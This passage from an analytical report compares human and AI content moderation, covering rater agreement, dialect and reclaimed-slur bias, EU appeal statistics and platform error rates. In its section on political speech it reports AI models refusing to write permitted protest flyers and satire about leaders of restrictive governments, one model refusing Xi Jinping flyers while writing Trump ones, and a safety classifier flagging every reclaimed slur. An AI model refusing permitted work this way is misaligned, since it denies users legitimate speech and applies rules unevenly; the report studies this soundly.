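For a single rater, the formula reduces to √ρ, so a score of 0.51 implies that ρ is about 0.26. The formula then predicts 0.64 for two raters and 0.72 for three. Movva and colleagues also measured 0.72 for three raters. GPT-4's score of 0.59 falls between the scores for one and two raters, making it equivalent to about one and a half raters.

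GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most of the crowd thought unsafe. In 17 of them, the chatbot had given innocuous advice on a sensitive subject such as health or relationships. GPT-4 also rated 21 conversations unsafe that most of the crowd thought safe. In 15 of those, the chatbot had made a biased remark that people did not find harmful, or had failed to condemn a hateful one. GPT-4 still matched the crowd's majority on 86% of conversations, while Google's specialists, who wrote the company's guidelines, matched it on only 66%. Choosing reviewers by their agreement with the crowd would therefore have favored GPT-4 over the specialists.

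GPT-4 is obsolete, but newer models show the same advantage over individual reviewers. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians and an AI model rated chatbot replies to simulated users with mental health problems. A clinician's ratings correlated at 0.49 with the model's and at 0.41 with another clinician's. By the same formula, the model predicted a clinician's ratings about as well as the average of two other clinicians would. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two small commercial models and three people rated 80 examples for safety, and the models agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with each other. Comparisons with individuals favor any model that gives the typical answer, so comparing a model with a panel is a harder test.

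Some evidence, however, suggests that human reviewers do add something. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared models with people on several scoring rubrics. On one rubric, a third person's ratings were closer to those of two other people than ratings from models without special training were. Using a panel of models did not solve the problem, because between 55% and nearly 100% of the variation in human ratings, depending on the rubric, could not be predicted from the models' ratings. Some of that variation was presumably due to carelessness, which nobody could predict.

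To replace a crowd of people with a crowd of models, a platform would need models that apply the same standard. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that individual models were reasonably consistent with themselves but often disagreed with each other about what was safe. A vote among such models may mostly reflect which ones the platform included.

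### Choosing who votes

The make-up of a crowd matters for the same reason. In most datasets it depends on who signed up for the work, and a majority vote then hides whose views were counted. Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning as a way to choose openly whose views count. Much like a film recommendation service, it predicts how each rater would score a new comment from their past answers and from traits such as age, sex and politics.

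The researchers trained the system on 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280. A developer fills twelve jury seats by describing who should occupy each one. The system draws raters who fit the descriptions, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up, then reports the median verdict and how many juries would have decided differently. It can also find the smallest change to the seats that would reverse the verdict. A site could vary the seats by subject, for instance reserving four of the twelve for women when a comment appears under an article about women's rights.

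Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries this way. Compared with the dataset's raters, their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. These juries changed 14% of the system's decisions.

But none of the jurors reads the comment; one model predicts all twelve votes. On a scale from 0 to 4, its predictions differed from people's real scores by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a conventional classifier. An error of that size can easily change a vote if every score of 1 or more counts as toxic. And because the votes all come from the same model, a mistake about what an expression means can distort all twelve, whereas twelve real people might include someone who knew the expression. Drawing more juries does not remove this kind of error, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge.

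Demographic traits are also only a rough guide to how someone will vote. In Dutta and colleagues' data, agreement between raters from different groups (Black, LGBTQ and neither) was 80–84% as high as agreement within a group. Age, sex, education and ethnicity explained only 1–3% of the differences in whether AOL's users sided with the AI or the moderators. Movva and colleagues found that people of the same race and sex often differed as much in their agreement with GPT-4 as the whole pool did. Small average differences between groups can still decide close votes, which may be how the moderators' juries changed so many outcomes. For a case that depends on local slang, though, it would make more sense to choose jurors who know the slang than jurors who match a demographic description.

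### Can models predict how people will split?

If a model could predict how divided people would be about a post, as well as the majority view, a platform could send contested posts to a panel and let the model decide the rest. GPT-4 failed an early test of this ability. Movva and colleagues asked it whether white raters or raters of another race would find a conversation less safe, and its answers were almost uncorrelated with the real differences.

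*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* reports the most thorough test, which covered hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. The researchers asked language models of five sizes what share of people would give a certain label. A share of *p* implies a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) in people's answers, which is largest when they split evenly. On a random sample of posts from the hate speech dataset, the best language model's predicted variance correlated at 0.46 with the actual variance. A much smaller model trained on thousands of human labels reached 0.55.

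The models did badly on the posts that divided people most. For hate speech, even the best set-up misjudged how raters split by 17 percentage points on average, and the small trained models were off by about 25. The researchers had picked posts on which the minority made up between a third and a half of the raters, so guessing 50% for every post would never have been off by more than 17 points. The models had a harder task because they weren't told that these posts were contested, but a platform would need them to recognise that.

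Models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, did worse than ordinary models on these divisive posts in 82% of comparisons. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, the reasoning models' responses usually treated the guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary models' responses took into account how people's backgrounds might differ. Longer reasoning rarely improved the reasoning models' results. Larger models predicted the majority label better, but size helped less in predicting how people would split on contested posts.

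Those models date from early 2025, and today's are far stronger. But the 2026 study *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* reached a similar conclusion about emotions. More capable models may not improve much at this if their training keeps rewarding a single correct answer.

Comparing several models may work better than asking one model to estimate how people would split. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, models disagreed mostly where people did. The researchers also compared the models with a coder whose answers weren't used to sort the texts into clear and ambiguous ones. In the studies where human coders were more consistent, the models' agreement with that coder averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Most models were also more likely to change their answers on ambiguous texts after small changes to the instructions. A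 platform could ask people to review content when models disagree or when a model's answer changes in this way.

Researchers are also trying to teach models the spread of opinion directly. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) introduced a method that adjusts a model's internal signals so that its answers follow the distribution of human ratings, without retraining the model. The method learns from individual people's answers, so a platform that kept only the majority label for each post could not train it.

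## Whose speech people and models misjudge

A model or panel that agrees with the majority on most posts can still make most of its mistakes on one group's posts. Bias here means that a reviewer wrongly removes posts or misses violations more often for one group than for another. Suppose groups A and B each post 500 items, 400 allowed and 100 that break a rule.

| | Allowed posts removed, group A | Allowed posts removed, group B | Violations missed, both groups | Accuracy |
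|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First reviewer | 20 (5%) | 20 (5%) | 20 | 94% |
| Second reviewer | 4 (1%) | 36 (9%) | 20 | 94% |

The two reviewers are equally accurate, but the second is nine times as likely to remove an allowed post from group B as one from group A. Missed violations usually harm the people a post attacks, so a reviewer can harm a group both by removing its members' jokes and by leaving up abuse aimed at them.

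Researchers can't show bias by counting removals alone, because one group may break the rule more often. They also have to establish which removals were wrong, and people disagree about that when posts involve slurs or dialect.

### Reviewers' beliefs and identities

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans about their beliefs and had them rate 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people. One read, "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five others were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and five contained swearing.

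Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the prejudiced posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which corresponds to about a third of the variation in ratings. Conservatives also rated these posts as less racist (−0.44). Black participants found them slightly more offensive than white participants did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5.

Beliefs mattered much less for the dialect posts. The correlation between racist beliefs and rating these posts as racist was 0.09, and Black and white participants found them about equally offensive. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which also contained slurs or swearing. Conservatives rated the dialect posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist. Judging by the first study, reviewers' beliefs are more likely to cause missed violations than false removals.

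These participants gave their own opinions, and a moderator following a detailed rule has less room to do so. But Sap and colleagues point out that other researchers found bias against African American English even in datasets whose raters worked from detailed definitions.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared how African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group who were neither rated the same 25,500 news comments. The average differences were mostly small and varied in direction. The largest was for threats, where the control group's odds of calling a comment a threat were 29% lower than the African American group's and 18% lower than the LGBTQ group's. But African American raters were slightly less likely than the control group to call a comment an insult, and the two groups did not clearly differ on toxicity in general.

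The groups differed more on particular comments than they did on average. On about one comment in eight, the African American group's toxicity rating differed from the control group's by at least a point on a four-point scale, and the LGBTQ group's did so about as often. Of those comments, 71% mentioned one of the identities in the study, compared with about half of the comments on which the groups gave the same rating. The raters from these communities were stricter than the control group on some comments and more lenient on others. Some of the differences must be due to chance, since only five people from each group rated each comment.

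Members of the same group did not agree with each other especially well either. Dutta and colleagues analysed the same ratings and found an alpha for toxicity of 0.20 among the African American raters, 0.24 in the control group and 0.27 among the LGBTQ raters.

### What a reviewer has to know

Reclaimed slurs are a hard test of whether members of a group can settle what its speech means. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 100 posts containing the n-word, 100 containing a homophobic slur and 100 containing "bitch". Six to nine people from communities that have reclaimed the word judged each post. Their agreement (alpha) on whether the writer had used the word in a reclaimed sense was 0.21 for "bitch", 0.10 for the homophobic slur and −0.03 for the n-word, where they agreed no more than they would by chance.

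The raters saw only the text, and some lacked the cultural knowledge to understand it. One tweet mentioned wanting "a lemonade moment", which one reader took as a reference to Beyoncé and another thought was nonsense. In several posts the homophobic slur was British or Australian slang for a cigarette, so a moderator who didn't know the slang could remove a remark about smoking. Another who had never heard "Cheesehead" used as an insult could leave up that slur against Dutch people.

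TikTok's language and market specialists offer this kind of local knowledge, and their union says their jobs are at risk. Chance's raters came from networks for people who work in AI, and they had no training for the task. Trained moderators might agree more, but they would still have to guess who was speaking.

### What models learned from human labels

Models can learn racial bias from the people who label their training data. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that raters' toxicity labels in several widely used datasets correlated with features of African American English. Models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect, or by Black Americans, as offensive. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on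 five collections of tweets and found evidence of racial bias in all five.

This can affect tools that platforms use, such as Google's Perspective API. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which Perspective was more likely to score harmless tweets by drag queens as toxic than tweets by known white supremacists. *Annotators with Attitudes* reports that Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the judgments of raters with more racist beliefs, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

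The evidence on reclaimed slurs is clearer. Chance and colleagues asked raters whether they would want each post reported if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and again if the author did not. They compared the share who said yes with Perspective's score, which also runs from 0 to 1. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when raters assumed a Black author and 0.14 when they assumed a non-Black author. Perspective scored no post containing the word below 0.40. A Black user's post would therefore have received roughly the score that raters thought suitable for a non-Black user's. For "bitch", which people of all kinds now use casually, the corresponding gaps were 0.18 and 0.22.

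Classifiers can overreact to other words too. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of harmless queer slang, includes a word that is a misogynistic insult in ordinary English but can mean "amazing" among queer speakers. Two older classifiers flagged 8% and 31% of the collection as toxic. The second had been chosen because it was good at detecting implied hate, and a classifier that looks for hidden insults may well flag more harmless text. These figures show false alarms, but showing bias would require the classifiers' error rates on comparable slang from other groups.

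### Whether newer systems do better

As Google withdraws Perspective, platforms are turning to language models. *Policy Over Purpose* tested eight of these systems on Chance's 300 posts, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation tool and Llama Guard 3. Perspective was among the weakest, which suggests some progress. But the newer systems' agreement with the raters' majority judgment was still poor, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. According to that majority, about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's tool, when given explicit definitions, were more accurate than a program that labeled every post reclaimed. WildGuard, which was built to screen chatbot requests, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

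The systems did worst on the n-word, and the paper argues that they serve Black users worst. That may be true, but this test cannot establish it, because the raters agreed about the n-word no more than expected by chance. They agreed more about the homophobic slur and most about "bitch". Even someone who understood every post perfectly might have matched the raters' majority on the n-word no better than the models did. The raters also had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the paper's description of the models' task doesn't include that instruction.

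In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) combined ten older datasets of human labels. OpenAI's moderation tool scored a macro-F1 of 0.77 and Llama Guard 0.74, while a model the researchers trained on the same datasets scored 0.89. Some of the labels are hard to defend. Raters had marked "and he was given a traditional moslem sea burial" as hateful or offensive, so the scoring counted OpenAI's tool as correct for flagging it and Llama Guard as wrong for letting it through. A model can score better on such items by copying the raters' overreaction to a word like "moslem", and a model trained on their labels is the most likely to learn that overreaction.

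Language models still show dialect bias, which *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) both describe. However, correcting someone's grammar is a different failing from removing their post, and a model might do one without the other. Neither the slur audit nor Machlovi's benchmark repeated the 2019 dialect tests, and both used models well behind the best of late 2026, so they don't show how far the old gap has narrowed.

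### Languages other than English

Meta says its newer AI systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was about 80 languages. It also says they understand regional code words and slang, but gives no accuracy figures for individual languages. A system can cover a language by returning a decision on every post, even if many of those decisions are wrong.

An overall score could hide poor results in less common languages, just as it can hide mistakes on borderline posts. The outside evidence in earlier sections is too limited to confirm or refute Meta's claim. Some Meta employees have complained that the systems struggle outside English, and all six models in the Zefr study misclassified the same Japanese video, but neither the complaints nor the study gives an error rate for any individual language.

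Replacing moderators with a mediocre model would make review worse in languages for which Meta employed good local reviewers, but might improve it in languages for which Meta had none, where users may have had a moderator working from a translation or no review at all. A useful test would therefore compare the model, in each language, with the review that users actually received.

### Political criticism and the Oversight Board's test

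Groups can also differ in which governments they criticise. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes an experiment on ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. In March 2026 the researchers asked each one to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no such laws or seldom enforce them. The researchers sent all requests in English from Australia, where none of the laws applied.

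The table shows how often some of the models refused to write the flyer or limerick.

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| All ten models | 14% | 34% |

Some refusals cited local law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the King of Thailand, citing the country's ban on insulting royalty. Others cited general policies that the model did not apply elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and once wrote that it could not make one about "any other political leader" either. But it produced all five flyers requested against Donald Trump.

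The Board could not determine the cause, but the laws probably don't fully explain it. Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate. The models also didn't generally avoid discussing restrictive governments, since they refused to give a yes-or-no opinion 41% of the time whether or not the government was restrictive.

This experiment tested what models would write, not whether they would remove someone else's post. A model that declines to draft a flyer against the Thai king might still recognise that a platform's rules allow one. The results are a reason to test moderation too, by having models judge the same criticism of King Charles and of King Vajiralongkorn under the same rule. Human moderators should take the same test, because they may also be more cautious about criticism of governments that punish it, particularly if they live under one.

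The Oversight Board used a small language model to count refusals, giving it written criteria for what counted as one. The model matched the reviewers' consensus on 97% of a test sample, and agreement among the reviewers was also high, with an alpha of 0.96. People and models can both apply a rule almost uniformly if it is narrow enough and the answer is in the text. In moderation, reclaimed slurs seldom meet those conditions.

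### Whether a human reviewer corrects the model

In this invented example, a platform uses the second reviewer from the start of this section as its model. The model wrongly flags 4 allowed posts from group A and 36 from group B, and a person then checks every flag.

| Person checking the flags | Group A posts wrongly removed | Group B posts wrongly removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 4 | 36 |
| Someone equally careful with both groups | 2 | 18 |
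| Someone who shares the model's misreading | 2 | 32 |
| Someone who understands group B's speech | 2 | 4 |

All three reviewers reduce wrongful removals. But with an even-handed reviewer, group B still has nine times as many allowed posts removed as group A, and with a reviewer who shares the model's misreading, it has sixteen times as many. The two groups' numbers of wrongful removals are close only when the reviewer's errors are distributed differently from the model's.

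Reviewers are therefore poorly suited to checking a model trained on labels from people like them. Meta's language models, which learned partly from its reviewers' past decisions in appeals, may share those reviewers' misreadings of a dialect, and similar reviewers would correct few of those errors. In 2019, Sap and colleagues proposed telling raters about a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race before they judged it, which might help reviewers see what the model missed. Choosing reviewers by race alone looks less promising, because Black and white participants in the later study rated the dialect posts about equally offensive.

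Reviewing flagged posts also doesn't catch violations that were never flagged. A politely worded racist post may never reach a reviewer, and if it did, reviewers who share its assumptions would be the most likely to let it pass.

### Is a model's bias easier to fix?

Someone who favours automation might reply that a model's bias can at least be measured and changed. The claim about measurement is largely right. The Oversight Board's researchers wrote 280 requests that differed only in the task, the place and the target, and sent each one five times to each of the ten models, 14,000 in all. A moderator would notice the pattern and get tired of it. *Annotators with Attitudes* could show its 641 participants only 15 posts each.

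Even so, a platform has to know which posts belong to which group. It seldom knows a user's race, and software that detects dialect is an imperfect substitute. The dialect detector in that study had a correlation of 0.60 with detectors that also account for race. Outsiders depend on what the company publishes, and Meta has not published its error rates by language.

Changing a model's behavior is less reliable than measuring it. When *Policy Over Purpose* added explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's tool improved, but Llama 3 and another general model got worse. The definitions changed the models' explanations more consistently than their decisions. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave fixed kinds of output that the researchers could not adjust through instructions.

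Google's ShieldGemma got better at recognising reclaimed language after the researchers added a statement that such language does not break the rule, and its F1 on this task rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The researchers interpret this as a general drop in strictness. The statement may also have helped the model tell the two uses apart, since the fall was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, but it would also have let through more real abuse.

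More precise instructions may not be enough when the missing information is about a post's author. Chance's raters often changed their minds about a post when they imagined a different person writing it. A platform could give moderators or models that information, but it would first have to ask users about their race or sexuality, or guess, and many users would object to either.

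## What appeals reveal about first decisions

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, lets users appeal a platform's decision to the platform itself and requires platforms to publish the results. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions this way since the law took effect, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. That figure covers only appealed decisions, so it is not the error rate for all moderation decisions, and it shows very little about whether people or models make better first decisions.

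### Reversals inside the platforms

The reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that platforms reverse, may have risen recently. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that platforms reversed their decisions in 39% of 45.3 million complaints. The rates ranged from under 10% at YouTube to 46% at TikTok and over 90% at the online retailer SHEIN.

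The YouTube figure is a reason to be careful with this tally. For the first half of 2025, Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) lists roughly 490,000 complaints about YouTube content and 1.7 million about YouTube adverts. YouTube reversed 56% of the content decisions it ruled on. Maynard's tally gives 7 million complaints for the next six months and a reversal rate of 9.6%. YouTube's accuracy can hardly have changed that much in half a year, so the two sources probably count different things. Also, most of YouTube's reversals in the first half concerned whether a video could earn money, not whether it was harmful.

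Facebook's figures are more useful because they separate complaints about removals from complaints about posts left up. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), users complained about 2.25 million removals of posts and other ordinary content in the first half of 2025, and Facebook restored 35% of them. People who had reported something that Facebook left up complained 1.94 million times, and Facebook reversed its decision in only 10% of those cases.

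### Reversals by outside bodies

EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body whose decisions are not binding, but few do. Maynard counted about one such dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided themselves.

One of these bodies is Appeals Centre Europe, which started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, according to Tech Policy Press (2025). Its staff judge whether a platform followed its own policies, with reference to human rights. The table comes from the centre's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* and covers cases in which the staff could review the content.

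| Platform's decision | Cases reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left content up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended an account | Under 150 | 35% |
| All cases | 2,907 | 59% |

In another 7,378 cases, the platform didn't send the content and the Centre ruled for the user by default. Adding these would raise the share of overturned decisions from 59% to 88%, but nobody at the Centre had judged the content. Some of these defaults come from disputes about sharing data. In 2025 YouTube said the Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). YouTube and the Centre have since reached an agreement.

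The same problem affects other bodies' results. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports that the German body User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84% of concluded proceedings, but in 72% of those with a substantive legal review. It was written by Eder, Russo and colleagues, who work for User Rights and for a company that sells moderation software.

Even the 59% depends heavily on who brings the cases. Three civil society groups that look for hate speech supplied over 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content left up, and the Centre sided with them 68% of the time. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its cases. Most of its disputes involved Slovak hate speech that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. In such cases, the Centre may have "overturned" decisions that no human or model had actually made.

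The Centre disagreed with Facebook in 55% of the reviewed cases about content left up, whereas Facebook had reversed only 10% of such decisions after complaints. The totals fit three explanations: the groups may choose stronger cases than ordinary users do, the Centre may read the rules more strictly, or Facebook may be too reluctant to admit mistakes.

The Oversight Board has overturned Meta in most of the cases it has decided, but that record is an even worse guide to ordinary moderation. The Board picks a small number of cases because they are difficult or important, so one would expect a high reversal rate even if Meta's routine decisions were excellent. The Board's recommendations probably affect more posts than its individual rulings. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations and had committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it could.

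### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 5% of the removals are wrong. Of the 500 users whose posts it wrongly removed, 20% appeal, which makes 100 appeals. Of the 9,500 whose posts did break a rule, 1% appeal, which adds 95. An appeal body that never makes a mistake restores the 100 posts and rejects the other 95 appeals. Its reversal rate is 100 out of 195, or 51%, even though 95% of the removals were right. The other 400 wrongly removed posts stay down because nobody appealed.

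More generally, if *e* is the share of removals that are wrong, *w* the share of wrongly affected users who appeal and *r* the share of rightly affected users who appeal, a perfect appeal body produces:

reversal rate = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*)

This equals the error rate, *e*, only if both groups of users are equally likely to appeal.

| Removals that are wrong | Wrongly affected users who appeal | Rightly affected users who appeal | Reversal rate |
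|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 51% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 31% |
| 1% | 20% | 1% | 17% |

If the first row described a model and the third described moderators, the moderators would have a much lower reversal rate despite making twice as many mistakes. This could easily happen in practice, because models and moderators remove different kinds of content. A spammer who loses one of a thousand adverts has little reason to appeal, while someone accused of bullying may be angry enough to do so. On Facebook in the EU, users made about 4 complaints for every 100 spam removals and 23 for every 100 bullying removals.

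Google Shopping appeals are an extreme example of selection. Users appealed fewer than 0.07% of its automated moderation actions in the first half of 2025, and Google overturned 71% of the appealed actions that it closed. The overturned actions made up less than 0.05% of all automated actions. The real error rate could be far higher than 0.05% if most affected sellers didn't appeal, but it could also be far below 71%.

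The reversal rate on appeal can overstate how often a moderation system is wrong. Google publishes both appeal results and a direct check of accuracy for Google Maps. It reversed 61% of the decisions it ruled on after complaints, but when people checked a random sample of contributions, such as reviews and photographs, they found that the automated system had made the right decision 88% of the time. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the sample included contributions that Google had left up.

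Counting restored posts as a share of all removals has the opposite problem, because it treats every unappealed mistake as a correct decision. In the EU, Facebook restored about 3 posts after a complaint for every 100 it removed. Yet according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), over 90% of removals on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram were correct worldwide, and about one in ten removals was a mistake. The periods and regions differ, but if about one in ten of Facebook's EU removals was also a mistake, appeals corrected only about a third of them.

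### Who decided first

None of these reversal rates separates first decisions made by people from those made by models. The closest public substitute is probably Facebook's breakdown by policy, because automation makes nearly all removals under some policies and few under others. The table gives EU figures for the first half of 2025. The complaint rates are approximate because some complaints concern earlier removals.

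| Policy | Removals by automation | Complaints per 100 removals | Restored per 100 complaints |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spam | 99% | 4 | 27 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14 | 55 |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 3 | 94 |
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 71% | 17 | 41 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21 | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23 | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18 | 16 |

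Facebook restored only 12–17% of appealed content under the three policies where people made most removals, and 27–94% under the four where automation did. Human reviewers may have made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may also have been harder to identify on appeal because the policies differ. Deciding whether a comment is bullying takes more judgment than checking whether a photograph shows a nipple, and a second reviewer with the same training may repeat the first reviewer's mistake or simply defer to them.

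Unlike Facebook, the outside reviewers at Appeals Centre Europe overturned similar shares of removals for nudity (48%), hate speech (45%) and harassment (43%). The comparison is rough because the Centre's cases come from several platforms and include only 77 hate speech removals and 40 harassment removals. Still, it suggests that Facebook's low reversal rates for hateful conduct and bullying may partly depend on who hears the appeal.

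The EU also keeps a public database of individual moderation decisions, which is supposed to record the use of automation. It is much less dependable than the Reddit logs in *The Gray Area*, which recorded whether a bot or a person took each action. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million entries from eight platforms. Facebook and Instagram marked none of their entries as fully automated, although they reported extensive automated moderation elsewhere. X marked almost all of its entries as involving no automation, although it had supposedly made the decisions on the day people posted the content.

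TikTok's reversal rate is easier to interpret because automated systems make most of its removals. In the first half of 2026, they made 94% of its EU removals without human review, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). TikTok's high reversal rate in late 2025 therefore probably reflects automated decisions more than human ones. But without a separate reversal rate for the remaining 6%, we can't compare the two kinds of decision.

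### Who heard the appeal

EU law requires qualified staff to supervise appeals, but the published totals don't show whether those staff judged each post from scratch or approved a model's recommendation. Across Facebook and Instagram, half of complaints by affected users received a decision within 0.9 hours. A person can review a short post in that time, so speed alone does not show that a model made the decision.

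A platform can lower its reversal rate without making better decisions. If the same model judged both the post and the appeal, with no new information, it would almost always reach the same decision. Training a model on past appeal decisions, as Meta has done, could have a similar effect. The model would learn to predict appeal reviewers' decisions, so reversals would fall even if those reviewers consistently misunderstood a dialect.

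Even when a person hears the appeal independently, a reversal doesn't necessarily mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. In the earlier example, 60% of qualified reviewers would remove a post. If one reviewer removes it and another, chosen at random, hears the appeal, the second will restore it 40% of the time. A platform that received only appeals of this kind would reverse 40% of the appealed decisions without correcting any clear errors.

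Such appeals also make the platform more lenient. If every removal is appealed, a post that 60% of reviewers would remove stays down only when two reviewers in a row favour removal, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. The post therefore usually stays up, even though most reviewers would remove it. Complaints from people who reported the post could have the opposite effect, but on Facebook they succeed much less often than appeals against removal.

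Appeals can also bring new information. The user who posted the recruitment still could explain that "great benefits, apparently" was a joke and point to earlier posts mocking the armed group. If a second reviewer then restored the image, that would correct the outcome, but the first reviewer's decision may have been sensible without that context. Google says it sometimes reverses decisions because of information from appellants. A count of such reversals would show how much context matters, but not whether a model would have guessed better than the moderator.

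### YouTube's switch to automation in 2020

The pandemic created something close to a natural experiment, because researchers could compare results before and after a change they didn't control. In March 2020 YouTube sent many reviewers home and let software remove more videos without a person checking them first. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes April to June as the first full quarter under this arrangement.

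| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | About 11 million |
| Appeals | | About twice as many |
| Share of appeals that led to reinstatement | 25% | 50% |

The earlier removal total comes from Tubefilter (2020). Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) gives the later total and the change in appeals, and Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* gives the reinstatement rates.

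If appeals doubled and twice the share succeeded, the number of reinstated videos roughly quadrupled. Removals less than doubled, so reinstatements more than doubled as a share of removals, to a little under 1.5%. The share of removals that users appealed rose only slightly and stayed below 3%, so a large change in users' willingness to appeal probably doesn't explain the result. The simplest explanation is that YouTube wrongly removed a larger share of videos when people checked fewer of them.

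But YouTube also made its software more cautious, choosing to remove too much rather than leave up too much. In sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy, and removals more than tripled. Lowering the threshold for removal leads to more false removals even if the classifier is just as good. Some of the increase in reinstatements therefore came from a decision by YouTube's managers, but the published figures don't show how much.

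YouTube also made appeals easier and assigned more resources to them. Easier appeals could have brought in more people with good cases, or more with bad ones. But the company stopped giving channels a strike, a formal penalty, when software removed a video without human review, which gave wrongly affected users less reason to appeal. The kinds of video people uploaded may also have changed during lockdowns, and the new arrangement was already partly in place in the first quarter.

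The episode is still good evidence that human checks had prevented many false removals. It is weaker evidence about missed violations, because these figures exclude videos the software never flagged, and some of the additional removals presumably took down harmful videos sooner. YouTube's 2020 classifiers could not read and apply a written policy as today's language models do, so repeating the switch now might produce a very different result.

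### The error rates that platforms report

The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that the DSA requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems, so outsiders do not have to estimate those rates from appeals. The largest platforms must also report on their human moderators, but this duty covers matters such as qualifications and language skills, so the law provides no human error rate to compare with the automated one.

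The first reports to use a common EU template covered the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues collected these figures from them.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
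| YouTube, excluding adverts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Because nearly everything on Facebook is allowed, the site can catch only about half of violations and still have an accuracy that rounds to 100%. Taken literally, YouTube's figures mean that its automated systems miss more than 99.8% of violations, but Google says automation first detects the vast majority of the content that YouTube reviews and acts on. YouTube may have counted a violation as caught only if software removed it without human confirmation.

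Snapchat's figures of 95% recall, 94% precision and 84% accuracy cannot all come from the same test. In a test with 1,000 violations, a system with that recall and precision would catch 950, miss 50 and wrongly flag about 61 harmless items. If the test contained nothing else, the system would be right on 950 of 1,061 items, or about 90%. Any harmless items it correctly left alone would raise its accuracy further.

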